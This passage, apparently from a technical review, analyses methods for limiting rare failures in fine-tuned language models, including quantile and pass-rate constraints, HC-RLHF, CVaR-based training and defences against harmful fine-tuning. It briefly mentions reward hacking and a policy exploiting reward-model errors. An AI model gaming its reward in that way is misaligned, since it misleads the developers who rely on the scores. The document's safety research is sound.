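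RePULSe does not enforce a percentile, but a small change would make it do so. Suppose the target distribution is π restricted to failing responses. The average of ∇log π over this target equals ∇log f(x), where f(x) is the failure rate on the prompt. Since ∇log f = ∇f/f, a fixed coefficient c multiplies ∇f(x) by c/f(x). With c = 0.1, this multiplier is 10 at a failure rate of 1% and 100 at 0.1%, so it keeps growing even after the model has met the requirement. Replacing c with λf(x) would give λ∇f(x), which is exactly the gradient needed for the constraint. The proposal's weighted samples can provide an estimate of f(x).

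In limited tests, Zhao and colleagues found that a target made up only of failures was harder to learn and performed worse than the exponential one, probably because it provides no signal when none of the proposal's samples fail. A developer could train the proposal on the exponential target and apply the pass/fail weights only when updating the policy.

### Measuring a small failure rate

After training, the developer has to check whether the model meets the requirement. If the model's true failure rate is f, the rate measured from n independent responses has a standard error of √(f(1 − f)/n). For f = 1%, this is 0.31 percentage points with 1,000 responses and 0.10 with 10,000. A measured rate of 0.8% from 1,000 responses is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is below 1%.

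Showing that a model's failure rate is below a given limit takes the fewest responses when none of them fail. A model with a failure rate of 1% produces n passing responses in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. About 300 responses without a failure are therefore enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A 5% limit requires 59 such responses, and a 0.1% limit requires about 3,000.

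However, a good model will often fail such a small test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of producing 299 passing responses in a row. A larger sample leaves room for some failures at the same level of confidence:

| Responses tested | Most failures allowed | Chance that a model with a 0.5% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |

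These figures assume independent responses, ideally each to a different prompt. Suppose the model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others. A test with 100 prompts will include none of the failing prompts 37% of the time, no matter how many responses the developer samples for each. Checking a prompt-level constraint takes many more responses, about 300 for every prompt.

Sampling from a model that is more prone to failure can reduce the number of samples needed to measure rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of a harmful answer to a given query by shifting the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampling from this unsafe version, and reweighting the samples by their probability under the original model. The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities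 of about one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answers about 95% of the time. The estimate can still be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of failure that the original model is prone to, so it does not replace an upper bound from ordinary samples.

### HC-RLHF and a held-out safety test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a statistical check to training. The method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into two sets, trains a candidate model on one, and tests it on the other. If the candidate fails, the procedure returns no model, and the developer might keep the original.

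Candidate selection maximises helpfulness under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ.

The constant K compensates for evaluating the candidate many times on the same training data, which would otherwise make it look safer than it is. With the paper's settings, K is about 0.5 if the batch size in the formula for K counts all 128 responses in a training step. The average cost then has to be about half a standard deviation below the limit τ. If the costs followed a normal distribution, about 31% of responses could still exceed τ.

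The safety test samples a response to each of the m held-out prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

average cost + t × (standard deviation)/√m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution. The candidate passes if the bound is at most τ. The paper proves that the procedure returns an unsafe model with a probability of at most δ, which the researchers set to 10%. Here, "unsafe" means that the true average cost exceeds τ.

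The proof assumes that the held-out prompts are independent samples from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment, and that their average cost is normally distributed, a reasonable approximation for large samples. The guarantee applies to the whole procedure, not to each model that passes. If every candidate were slightly unsafe, up to 10% could pass, and all of those would be unsafe. A developer who kept training and testing new candidates until one passed would lose the guarantee. With ten slightly unsafe candidates and an independent test for each, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 65%.

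The researchers tested the guarantee by running the procedure 30 times with the small model Qwen2-1.5B, each time on 1,000 resampled training examples. No run returned an unsafe model, but every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that the pessimistic training worked but not whether the test would reject an unsafe candidate. Even if the 30 runs were independent, zero failures would only show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 9.5%, just under the guaranteed limit of 10%.

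In another experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was trained with five cost limits from 0 down to −12, and 4,000 examples were reserved for the test. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, with one run per setting. GPT-4o mini compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and judged HC-RLHF's more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29.

These limits are hard to interpret, though, because the researchers trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without the labels that make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe in Safe RLHF. A more basic problem is that the high-confidence guarantee applies to the average cost, not the share of bad responses. If 92% of responses have a cost of −1 and 8% have a cost of 10, the average is −0.12. With 4,000 held-out responses, the upper bound is typically about −0.06, so the model passes at a limit of zero even though 8% of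 its responses are bad.

The same test applies to a pass rate if the developer uses the failure indicator as the cost and α as the limit. Bounding the average cost then bounds the share of responses that the reward model scores as bad.

The t-test is a poor choice for this purpose because a small sample with no failures has a standard deviation of zero, so even ten responses would seem to prove that the model never fails. The paper's appendix gives Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume a normal distribution and is valid for any score with known limits. But it is very loose for small rates. Bounding the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 responses without a failure. The exact binomial calculation behind the figure of 299 is better. It needs no normal approximation, because the number of failures among independent responses follows a binomial distribution.

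With 4,000 held-out responses and a 1% limit, the binomial test allows up to 29 failures, or about 0.7%. It would nearly always reject a candidate whose true failure rate is exactly 1%, and would pass one with a rate of 0.5% about 98% of the time. Training for a 0.5% failure rate from the start is the equivalent of pessimistic candidate selection. With r₀ = 0 and a single prompt, this raises the required odds that a response passes from 99 to 199, which increases the multiplier by only 0.70β.

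## How results differ from maximising the mean reward

At a given KL divergence from the reference model, the exponential tilt by the reward has the highest mean reward, and Yang and colleagues prove that no other policy equals it. A policy that meets a percentile requirement by moving probability differently must therefore have a lower mean reward, a larger divergence, or both.

The size of the loss has an exact formula. Let π* be the tilt with penalty weight β, and let π be any policy with the same divergence from the reference model. Since log(π*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z, averaging over the responses of π gives

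KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π*) = E_π[r]/β − log Z,

and averaging over the responses of π* gives KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = E_π*[r]/β − log Z. Subtracting one from the other leaves

E_π*[r] − E_π[r] = β × KL(π ‖ π*).

A constrained model with almost the same mean reward at the same divergence must therefore be close to the mean-maximising policy, as Yang and colleagues also conclude. Even so, their worst responses can differ noticeably. For example, the divergence between a policy that fails 2% of the time and one that fails 1% of the time can be as little as about 0.003 nats.

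### A comparison with normally distributed rewards

Suppose the reference model's rewards on a prompt follow a standard normal distribution. The threshold is −0.84, their 20th percentile, so 80% of responses pass, and the developer requires 95% to pass. If the only other aim is to stay near the reference model, the best policy is the tilt by the indicator reward alone. As in the earlier example, this indicator tilt multiplies the probability of every passing response by 1.19 and that of every failing response by 1/4. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.094 nats.

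Under the reference model, passing responses have an average reward of 0.35 and failing ones −1.40. The indicator tilt changes the proportion of each but not these averages, so its mean reward is 0.95 × 0.35 + 0.05 × (−1.40) ≈ 0.26.

Tilting by the reward itself shifts the normal distribution of rewards up by 1/β without changing its shape, and gives a KL divergence of 1/(2β²) nats from the reference. At 0.094 nats, this reward tilt has a mean reward of 0.43, but only 89.9% of its responses pass. It needs 0.323 nats to reach 95%, more than three times as much as the indicator tilt needs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves that the mean can rise by at most √(2σ² × KL) when the reference rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². The reward tilt reaches that limit here, so no policy at 0.094 nats can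 have a higher mean.

At equal divergence, the two policies improve different responses:

| Percentile of the reward | Reference model | Indicator tilt (0.094 nats) | Reward tilt (0.094 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.64 | −0.84 | −1.21 |
| 50th | 0 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 95th | 1.64 | 1.73 | 2.08 |

The reward tilt gives higher rewards at every percentile above about the 17th. Much of its higher mean comes from improving responses that were already good, which does not raise the pass rate.

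A developer who also cares about the mean would use the weighted reward r + λ1{r ≥ t} instead of the indicator alone. With β = 2, the reward tilt has a pass rate of 91.0%, and meeting the 95% requirement takes λ ≈ 1.26. The resulting policy has a mean reward of 0.58 at a divergence of 0.176 nats. At the same divergence, the reward tilt has a mean reward of 0.59 and a pass rate of 92.4%. The constraint lowers the mean reward by about 0.014, compared with 0.17 for the indicator tilt.

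| Policy | KL (nats) | Mean reward | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator tilt | 0.094 | 0.26 | 95.0% |
| Reward tilt | 0.094 | 0.43 | 89.9% |
| Weighted reward, β = 2 | 0.176 | 0.58 | 95.0% |
| Reward tilt | 0.176 | 0.59 | 92.4% |
| Best-of-two | 0.193 | 0.56 | 96.0% |
| Reward tilt | 0.193 | 0.62 | 92.8% |
| Reward tilt | 0.323 | 0.80 | 95.0% |

Best-of-two sampling also gives up some mean reward for a higher pass rate, although nobody designed it to do so. Optimising the weighted reward gives the highest mean reward of any policy with the same divergence and pass rate.

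The constraint reduces the mean reward even less when failures are already rare. With β ≈ 0.82, the reward tilt fails 2% of the time. If the developer requires a failure rate of 1%, the weighted-reward policy has a mean of 1.237 at 0.768 nats. The reward tilt with the same divergence has a mean of 1.239 and fails 1.9% of the time. The constraint therefore nearly halves the failure rate while lowering the mean reward by 0.002. An evaluation with 10,000 responses could not detect that loss, because the standard error of the mean would be about 0.01.

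Comparing models at the same β instead of the same divergence makes the constraint appear to improve the mean reward as well as the tail. With β = 2, the constrained policy has a mean of 0.58 and the unconstrained one 0.50, but this is because the constrained policy has moved further from the reference model, 0.176 nats instead of 0.125. Its value on the penalised objective is lower, at 0.23 instead of 0.25.

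### When the constraint changes nothing

If maximising the mean already meets the requirement, the multiplier is zero and the constrained optimum is the plain reward tilt. Chittepu and colleagues note the same for a constraint on expected cost. In the normal example, this happens when β is at most about 1.24. Maximising the mean meets stricter requirements only if β is smaller, at most 0.67 for a pass rate of 99% and 0.44 for 99.9%.

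A developer willing to move far enough from the reference model therefore doesn't need a constraint on the reward that training already maximises. But a larger divergence gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model. *Information Theoretic Guarantees* cites experiments in which a more reliable "golden" reward fell as the policy drifted, while the trained reward kept rising. Reaching 95% at a divergence of 0.094 nats instead of 0.323 avoids some of that risk.

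A constraint makes a bigger difference when it applies to a second reward, such as harmlessness, while training maximises helpfulness. If the two rewards are independent, raising mean helpfulness leaves the harmlessness pass rate at 80% for every β, so the multiplier is never zero. With 0.323 nats, maximising helpfulness alone gives a mean helpfulness of 0.80 and a pass rate of 80%. Using 0.094 of those nats to meet the constraint lowers the mean to 0.68 and raises the pass rate to 95%. If the rewards have a correlation of −0.3, maximising helpfulness alone with 0.323 nats lowers the pass rate to 73%.

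Real rewards need not be normally distributed. *Information Theoretic Guarantees* points out that most reward models have no upper bound, and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies distributions in which extreme scores are more common than under a normal distribution. If the probability of very high scores falls more slowly than exponentially, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite and the reward tilt doesn't exist. A few extremely high scores can then dominate the mean. The indicator tilt avoids this problem because it multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, however high its score.

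### The experiments of Quantile-Guided Alignment

Wang and colleagues tested Quantile-Guided Alignment on conversation and code generation. They claim in the abstract that it significantly improved quality at the targeted tails while maintaining overall performance. The abstract contains no figures for either effect and omits the models, rewards, baselines and targeted percentiles.

The normal example shows that such a result is possible. If "overall performance" means the mean reward, a constraint on rare failures could lower it by too little to notice. But an unchanged mean also has two less favourable explanations. The constrained model may have moved further from the reference model than the baseline did, or the baseline may have fallen short of the highest mean available at its divergence. The second is plausible because Yang and colleagues report that best-of-n often achieves a better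 trade-off between reward and divergence than sophisticated reinforcement learning, which would be impossible if reinforcement learning reached the exact optimum. Telling these explanations apart would require the divergence of both models, which the abstract does not give.

Chittepu and colleagues make a similar claim for training on whole cost distributions, which improved harmlessness over Safe RLHF while helpfulness stayed competitive.

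### Chance-constrained fine-tuning

Entesari and Fazlyab give detailed results for their limit on the share of safety examples that get worse, but in their experiments the model learns to imitate example answers instead of learning from preferences. The loss on an example is the negative log-probability of its answer. The experiments use no reward model, and the constraint applies to the probability of fixed answers, not to the quality of what the model writes.

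The experiments simulate an attack in which someone fine-tunes a safe model on data that contains harmful answers. Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three open models (Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on 5,000 safe answers from the BeaverTails dataset. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful and half from one of three tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News), or solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K).

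Each training step uses ten task examples and ten safety examples. The method calculates the ordinary step for the task and checks whether, to a first approximation, it would satisfy the surrogate constraint. If so, the method takes that step unchanged. Otherwise, it subtracts the smallest multiple of the constraint's gradient that would satisfy the constraint. This avoids tuning a penalty weight or adjusting a multiplier between steps, but ten examples give only a noisy estimate of the constraint, so individual steps can still violate it.

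In the main experiments, the surrogate in effect strictly limits the average rise in loss, so its gradient gives equal weight to every safety example whose loss has risen, whether by 0.001 or by 2. Entesari and Fazlyab say the correction emphasises examples near or above the threshold, but this is not true with these settings.

To measure harm, they had each model answer 700 held-out harmful prompts. A classifier estimated the probability that the answer fell into each of several categories of harm, and an answer counted as harmful if the highest probability exceeded 0.4. They measured task accuracy on 200 test examples. The comparison included plain fine-tuning and seven published defences. The table gives averages over three random seeds, except for the aligned models:

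| Model and task | Harmful: aligned model | Harmful: plain fine-tuning | Harmful: chance constraint | Harmful: best other defence | Accuracy: plain fine-tuning | Accuracy: chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, SST-2 | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Qwen 4B, AG News | 35.0% | 54.5% | 34.0% | 35.8% | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen 4B, GSM8K | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
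| Qwen 9B, SST-2 | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.9% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen 9B, AG News | 54.6% | 67.2% | 53.6% | 50.9% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Qwen 9B, GSM8K | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 50.1% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama 8B, SST-2 | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 79.4% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Llama 8B, AG News | 78.6% | 91.5% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 98.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 77.8% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

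Plain fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers by 11 to 29 percentage points, while the chance constraint kept it within about a point of the aligned model's share in all nine cases. With the constraint, the smaller Qwen model's share on SST-2 also stayed below the aligned model's 35% under weaker attacks. It rose only from 31% to 34% as the proportion of harmful training examples rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 43% to 55% for plain fine-tuning.

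The abstract's claim that the method consistently outperforms the baselines is too strong. The method had the lowest share of harmful answers in only four of the nine cases. Its leads there were 0.5 to 2.3 points, while the standard deviation of its results across seeds was 1.5 to 3.2 points. On the larger Qwen model, at least one other defence was safer for each task.

Entesari and Fazlyab argue that a fair comparison ranks methods by how well they learn the task, counting only those that keep harm at the aligned model's level. This is reasonable, and it favours their method on GSM8K. With the smaller Qwen model, the two defences that gave slightly fewer harmful answers than the chance-constrained model, AsFT and SafeLoRA, solved only about 14% of the problems, fewer than the aligned model's 17%. The chance-constrained model solved 26.7%, but this was still far below the 63.3% that plain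 fine-tuning achieved.

### Evidence on the tail

These experiments provide little evidence about rare failures, since between a third and four fifths of the constrained models' answers counted as harmful. The tolerated 5% is the share of safety examples whose loss may rise too much, not the share of answers that may be harmful. Entesari and Fazlyab do not report how many examples exceeded the limit on loss increases.

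For the smaller Qwen model on SST-2, the median harm probability across prompts was 0.27 with the constraint and 0.45 with plain fine-tuning, and the 90th percentile was 0.73 compared with 0.89. Harm fell across the whole distribution, not specifically in the tail. On GSM8K, AsFT and SafeLoRA had lower 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of harm probability than the chance-constrained model.

The results for the larger Qwen model show why the share of harmful answers is not enough to measure harm. That share stayed at the aligned level, but the 90th percentile of the harm probability rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86. The variation between seeds was nearly as large as these increases, but the percentile rose on all three tasks, while SafeLoRA kept it between 0.76 and 0.78.

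The tolerated share α also had little influence on the results. On the smaller Qwen model with SST-2, raising α from 1% to 20% left the share of harmful answers between 30% and 32%, with no clear trend. The 90th percentile rose only from 0.70 to 0.73. α should have a larger effect, because the method is meant to let developers choose how many failures to accept.

One reason may be that the loss on fixed safe answers is a poor measure of how harmful the model's own answers are. The clearest evidence comes from a test that started from safer aligned models, produced with another defence called Antibody. Before the attack, 20.4% of the smaller Qwen model's answers were harmful. After fine-tuning under the chance constraint, between 34.7% and 37.8% were, even though the constraint was relative to that safer model. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that the loss evidently does not capture some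 of the extra safety, and add that they did not adjust their settings for the new starting point. They suggest scoring the model's own answers with a reward model instead, which would turn their method into a percentile constraint on the reward.

### Unequal training and a missing baseline

The comparisons did not hold KL divergence or training effort equal. All methods fine-tuned for 20 passes over the same 1,000 examples, but a step with the chance constraint took about twice as long as a plain one. Steps with two of the other defences, SafeGrad and AsFT, took 2.4 and 3.7 times as long as a plain one. The chance-constrained model also saw ten safety examples at each of about 2,000 steps, while plain fine-tuning used none. Entesari and Fazlyab tried several settings for their own method and took the other defences' settings from the original papers where they could. The extra tuning probably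 gave their method little advantage, because nearly all the settings they tried performed about equally well.

A more serious problem is that Entesari and Fazlyab never train a model with an ordinary limit on the average change in loss, though they write one down and argue that it would permit too many regressions. A fair test would keep the same safety examples and gradient correction and change only the constraint. The existing experiments show that this way of using safety data protects a model from harmful fine-tuning, but not that limiting the share of regressions works better than limiting the average change in loss.

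Entesari and Fazlyab also tested another way of solving the same constrained problem, using a multiplier that changes during training. It was about as safe as the original method on SST-2 and slightly less safe on AG News. On GSM8K it produced more harmful answers, 38.0% compared with 30.3%. However, the original method solved only 14% of the maths problems in this comparison, fewer than the aligned model. Its low harm therefore came with a failure to learn the task, which is the reason Entesari and Fazlyab give for discounting other defences.

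Neither their results nor the abstract of Quantile-Guided Alignment shows how a percentile constraint compares with maximising the mean at equal divergence. According to Yang and colleagues, researchers commonly compare methods by plotting mean reward against KL divergence. When both objectives are solved exactly, a constrained policy can never have a higher mean reward than the mean-maximising policy at the same divergence, so researchers also need to plot the pass rate or the chosen percentile against the divergence. They should train the mean-reward baseline with several values of β, since the penalty in a single run could be too strong or too weak.

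*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a different problem. Training a model to satisfy requirements that a program can check had lowered the quality of its responses, and the paper tests whether a stronger KL penalty could prevent this as well as its own method, CALIF, does. It trains the baseline with seven penalty weights from 0 to 0.05. At the highest weight, quality returned to the original model's level, but the score for satisfying the requirements rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. CALIF kept larger gains in this score at comparable quality.

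A similar test of a percentile constraint would need relatively few responses to detect a difference in the pass rate. In the normal example with β = 2, the pass rates at equal divergence are 95.0% with the constraint and 92.4% when maximising the mean. With about 700 responses from each model, this difference is twice its standard error. The difference of 0.014 in mean reward would need nearly 40,000 responses from each model to reach the same ratio. A small evaluation could therefore detect the constrained model's higher pass rate but miss its lower mean reward.

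## What a quantile constraint does not control

A quantile constraint limits how many responses score below the threshold t, but not how far below t they score. It also relies on the reward model's scores, which may differ from how people would rate the same responses.

### Rare failures can still be severe

Suppose a developer sets t = 0 and lets up to 5% of responses fail. Model C scores −1 on 4% of its responses, Model D scores −10 on 4%, and both score 1 on the rest. Both models satisfy the requirement and have the same pass rate and 5th percentile.

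Training on the constraint does not favour mild failures over severe ones either. If r₀ = 0, the best policy multiplies the probability of every failing response to a prompt by the same factor. Suppose the reference model scores −1 in 15% of cases, −10 in 5%, and passes in the other 80%. Raising the pass rate to 95% divides the rate of each kind of failure by four, to 3.75% and 1.25%. Severe failures still make up a quarter of all failures, and the average failing response still scores −3.25.

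A main reward r₀ can raise or lower this proportion. If r₀ is the constrained reward itself, the tilt suppresses severe failures more strongly than mild ones. With β = 5, the ratio of severe to mild failures falls by a factor of about 6. If r₀ measures helpfulness instead, the tilt can favor severe failures, because detailed harmful instructions can look more helpful than vague ones. Suppose 18% of the reference model's responses are mild failures and 2% are severe, and the severe ones score 1 higher on helpfulness than all other responses. With β = 0.5, the tilt raises the ratio of severe to mild failures by a factor of 7.4. Under a 5% limit on all failures, about 2.3% of responses are then severe failures, up from 2% before training.

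Adding a second, lower threshold can limit how low the worst responses score on average. Suppose no reward is lower than −10. If the only constraint is that at most 5% of responses may score below 0, the worst 5% could average −10. If, in addition, at most 0.5% may score below −5, the worst 5% average at least −5.5. However, only the lower end of the reward scale limits how bad the responses below the lowest threshold can be.

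### Measures that respond to severity

The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average reward of the worst fraction α of responses. At α = 0.05, it is −0.6 for model C and −7.8 for model D. This average cannot exceed the highest reward among those responses, which is the α-quantile, so a model with a CVaR of at least t also has an α-quantile of at least t.

CVaR belongs to a larger family, the spectral risk measures. For a cost C, they have the form

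ρ_w(C) = ∫₀¹ w(q) Q_C(q) dq,

where Q_C(q) is the quantile of the cost at level q. The weights w(q) are non-negative, integrate to 1 and never decrease as q rises, so a worse outcome never counts for less than a better one. Equal weights give the mean cost. A weight of 10 above q = 0.9 and zero below it gives the CVaR of the worst 10%. A single quantile isn't a spectral risk measure, because it puts all the weight on one level and ignores everything worse.

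CVaR is harder to optimise over policies than a pass rate. A standard formula expresses it as

CVaR_α(r) = max over s of { s − E[(s − r)₊]/α },

where (s − r)₊ is the shortfall of the reward below s, or zero if there is none. The maximum occurs where s is the quantile at level α. For a fixed s, the expression is linear in the policy's probabilities, but the best s depends on the policy.

As a result, the policies that satisfy a CVaR requirement need not form a convex set. Suppose policy A always scores 0, while policy B scores −2 in 2.5% of cases and 2 in the rest. The worst 5% of responses average 0 under either policy. If a system uses each policy half the time, 1.25% of responses score −2 and the next-worst score 0, so the worst 5% average −0.5. Both policies therefore meet a requirement that this average be at least 0, but their mixture does not, which cannot happen with a pass-rate requirement.

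A developer can fix s in advance and require

E[(s − r)₊] ≤ α(s − t).

This constraint guarantees a CVaR of at least t. It is an ordinary expectation constraint, so convex duality applies, and the weighted reward then penalises each failure in proportion to its shortfall. But a badly chosen s makes the constraint stricter than necessary.

The reference model has 15% of its responses at −1 and 5% at −10, and the constraint requires the worst 5% to average at least −2. With s = −1 and r₀ = 0, the share at −10 only has to fall from 5% to 0.56%, at a KL divergence of 0.033 nats. With s = 0, that share falls to 0.02% and the share at −1 falls from 15% to 9.8%, at 0.065 nats. Because the divergence depends on s, the developer has to search over s and solve a convex problem for each value.

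The solution with s = −1 still fails about 16% of the time, because mild failures barely affect this CVaR requirement. A developer who cares about the frequency and severity of failures needs both a quantile constraint and a CVaR constraint.

### Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning

An earlier method, RA-RLHF, trains a language model to maximise CVaR at one chosen level α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead train a single model that takes α as an input, so that users can choose how cautious it should be without retraining it. The objective is

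maximise E_α E_x[CVaR_α(G)], where G = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x, α)/π_ref(y|x)).

The CVaR applies to each prompt separately, and to the reward after subtracting the KL penalty. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Sample prompts and risk levels, and generate several responses for each combination.
2. Predict s for each combination with a second network. Training raises the prediction if less than a share α of responses fall below it and lowers it if more do.
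3. Give each response the score s − (s − G)₊/α and update the policy, with a correction because G itself depends on the policy.

All responses above s get the same score, and the others score lower the further they fall short. The paper proves convergence to a stationary point, which need not be the best policy.

When the KL penalty is inside the CVaR, the optimal policy is the same as in ordinary RLHF for every risk level α, provided that the policy can be any distribution. This optimum is the exponential tilt, where the penalty exactly offsets differences in reward, so G equals β log Z(x) for every response to a prompt. Its CVaR is therefore β log Z(x) at every α. No policy can do better, because CVaR never exceeds the average and the tilt already has the highest average of G. The risk level matters only because real training does not reach this optimum. If the penalty were outside the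 CVaR, α would change the optimum.

The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model. The conditioned version has five sets of adjustments to its attention parameters and mixes them according to α. This added about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time. The researchers trained it at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in between. The tasks were to write positive film reviews, to continue text without toxicity, and to answer prompts from a safety dataset harmlessly. The results for the safety prompts are CVaR values of the negative harm cost, so higher is better:

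| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Original model, told the risk level in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| RA-RLHF, a separate model for each tested level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
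| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The single conditioned model nearly matches the separate models, as does the RA-RLHF model trained at α = 0.1, which is within 0.1 of them at every level. An adjustable risk level therefore adds very little on this task. The evidence for it is stronger on film reviews, where at α = 0.8 the conditioned model scored 0.90 and the model trained at α = 0.1 scored 0.79, although the standard deviations across seeds were at least 0.20.

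The model trained at α = 0.9 did worse than the one trained at α = 0.1, even when tested at α = 0.8. If the two models reflected different trade-offs between the tail and the average, the α = 0.9 model should have done better in that test. The difference looks more like a failure to reach an optimum that both settings share.

Liu and colleagues also asked a separate language model to rate the safety of the answers. At α = 0.2 on the safety prompts, the separately trained RA-RLHF models won 56.4% of comparisons with the conditioned model. However, the main comparison includes no model trained on the plain average, so it does not show how much CVaR training improves on ordinary RLHF. The researchers acknowledge that there is no accepted way to choose α for a particular use, and that someone could choose a high value to make the model less cautious.

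### Comparing whole cost distributions

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD) is the method by Chittepu and colleagues that aims for costs no higher than the reference model's at every quantile, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance. It maximises the KL-penalised reward subject to

∫₀¹ w(q) (Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q))₊ dq ≥ κ,

where Q_ref and Q_π are the cost quantiles of the reference model and the trained model. The weights w(q) can emphasise the tail, and κ is the required total improvement.

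The constraint adds up reductions in cost without subtracting increases. Suppose the reference model has a cost of 0 in 99% of cases and 5 in the other 1%, while a trained model has a cost of −11 in 98% of cases and 50 in the other 2%. With equal weights, the reductions add up to 0.98 × 11 = 10.78, so the trained model satisfies the constraint at κ = 10, the value used in the experiments. But it fails twice as often as the reference model, and each failure has ten times the cost.

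This model's average cost is −9.78, so it would violate an ordinary limit of −10 on the expected cost, as in Safe RLHF. The paper proves that the reduction in spectral risk equals the weighted improvements minus the weighted deteriorations. Any model that reduces the risk by κ must therefore have weighted improvements of at least κ, but a model can have such improvements without reducing the risk by κ. RAD's constraint is thus looser than the expected-cost limit it replaces when the weights are equal, and looser than a direct requirement to reduce CVaR by κ when it uses CVaR weights.

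Chittepu and colleagues state that the full reduction in risk follows only if there are no deteriorations, which they say typically approach zero during training. The constraint encourages dominance but doesn't guarantee it, so a developer still has to compare the quantiles after training.

To train the model, RAD estimates the cost quantiles from a batch of responses. It then calculates how much each quantile affects the constraint by solving a smoothed optimal-transport problem, which means finding the way to turn one distribution into the other with the lowest total transport cost. A response gets a bonus for every quantile at or above its cost. Quantiles at which the trained model is already worse than the reference add almost nothing to the bonus, so in the example above, responses with costs of 5 and 50 get about the same bonus.

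The paper's gradient formula also omits a division by the probability density of the cost at each quantile. This is harmless in Li and colleagues' method, which follows a single quantile and needs only the direction of its gradient. RAD adds up many quantiles, so the omission changes their relative weights. The density is usually lowest in the tail, so omitting the division gives the tail less weight than intended.

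The experiments started from Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on example answers, and used reward and cost models trained on the BeaverTails preference data. The researchers tried seven weightings, with three random seeds each. The cost model judged which responses were safe. GPT-4o mini compared answers to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that played no part in training:

| Model | Safe responses | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses against Safe RLHF |
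|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, smoothed 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR of the worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

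Two of the seven RAD models gave fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF, although the paper says that RAD models consistently gave more than the baselines. Those two models' results also varied a lot across seeds, with standard deviations of 5 and 10 percentage points. The version with CVaR weights cut the share of unsafe responses from 7% to 3%, but it achieved only about 92% of Safe RLHF's reduction in average cost, and the reward model rated its answers as less helpful. The exponential, power and Wang weightings were about as helpful as Safe RLHF, so they offer the best compromise.

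RAD used a simpler policy-gradient method than Safe RLHF's PPO, which could explain part of the difference. But the equal-weights version used the simpler method too and was no safer than Safe RLHF, so the emphasis on the tail probably accounts for much of the gain. RAD rewarded the distance a smoothed percentile moved, whereas a quantile constraint limits the share of responses beyond a fixed threshold, so the poor result for the 90th percentile is not evidence against such a constraint.

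### Risk during generation

Nested risk measures apply CVaR or a similar measure at every token instead of once to the finished response. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds such a term to the DPO loss. The term measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the reference model's at each token, with extra weight on large differences. Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment also uses token-level nested measures.

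These methods define risk in terms of how generation proceeds. In Ra-DPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, risk means drifting away from the reference model. A harmful answer that the reference model readily gives involves no drift, so it would not count as risky by this measure.

### Errors in the reward model

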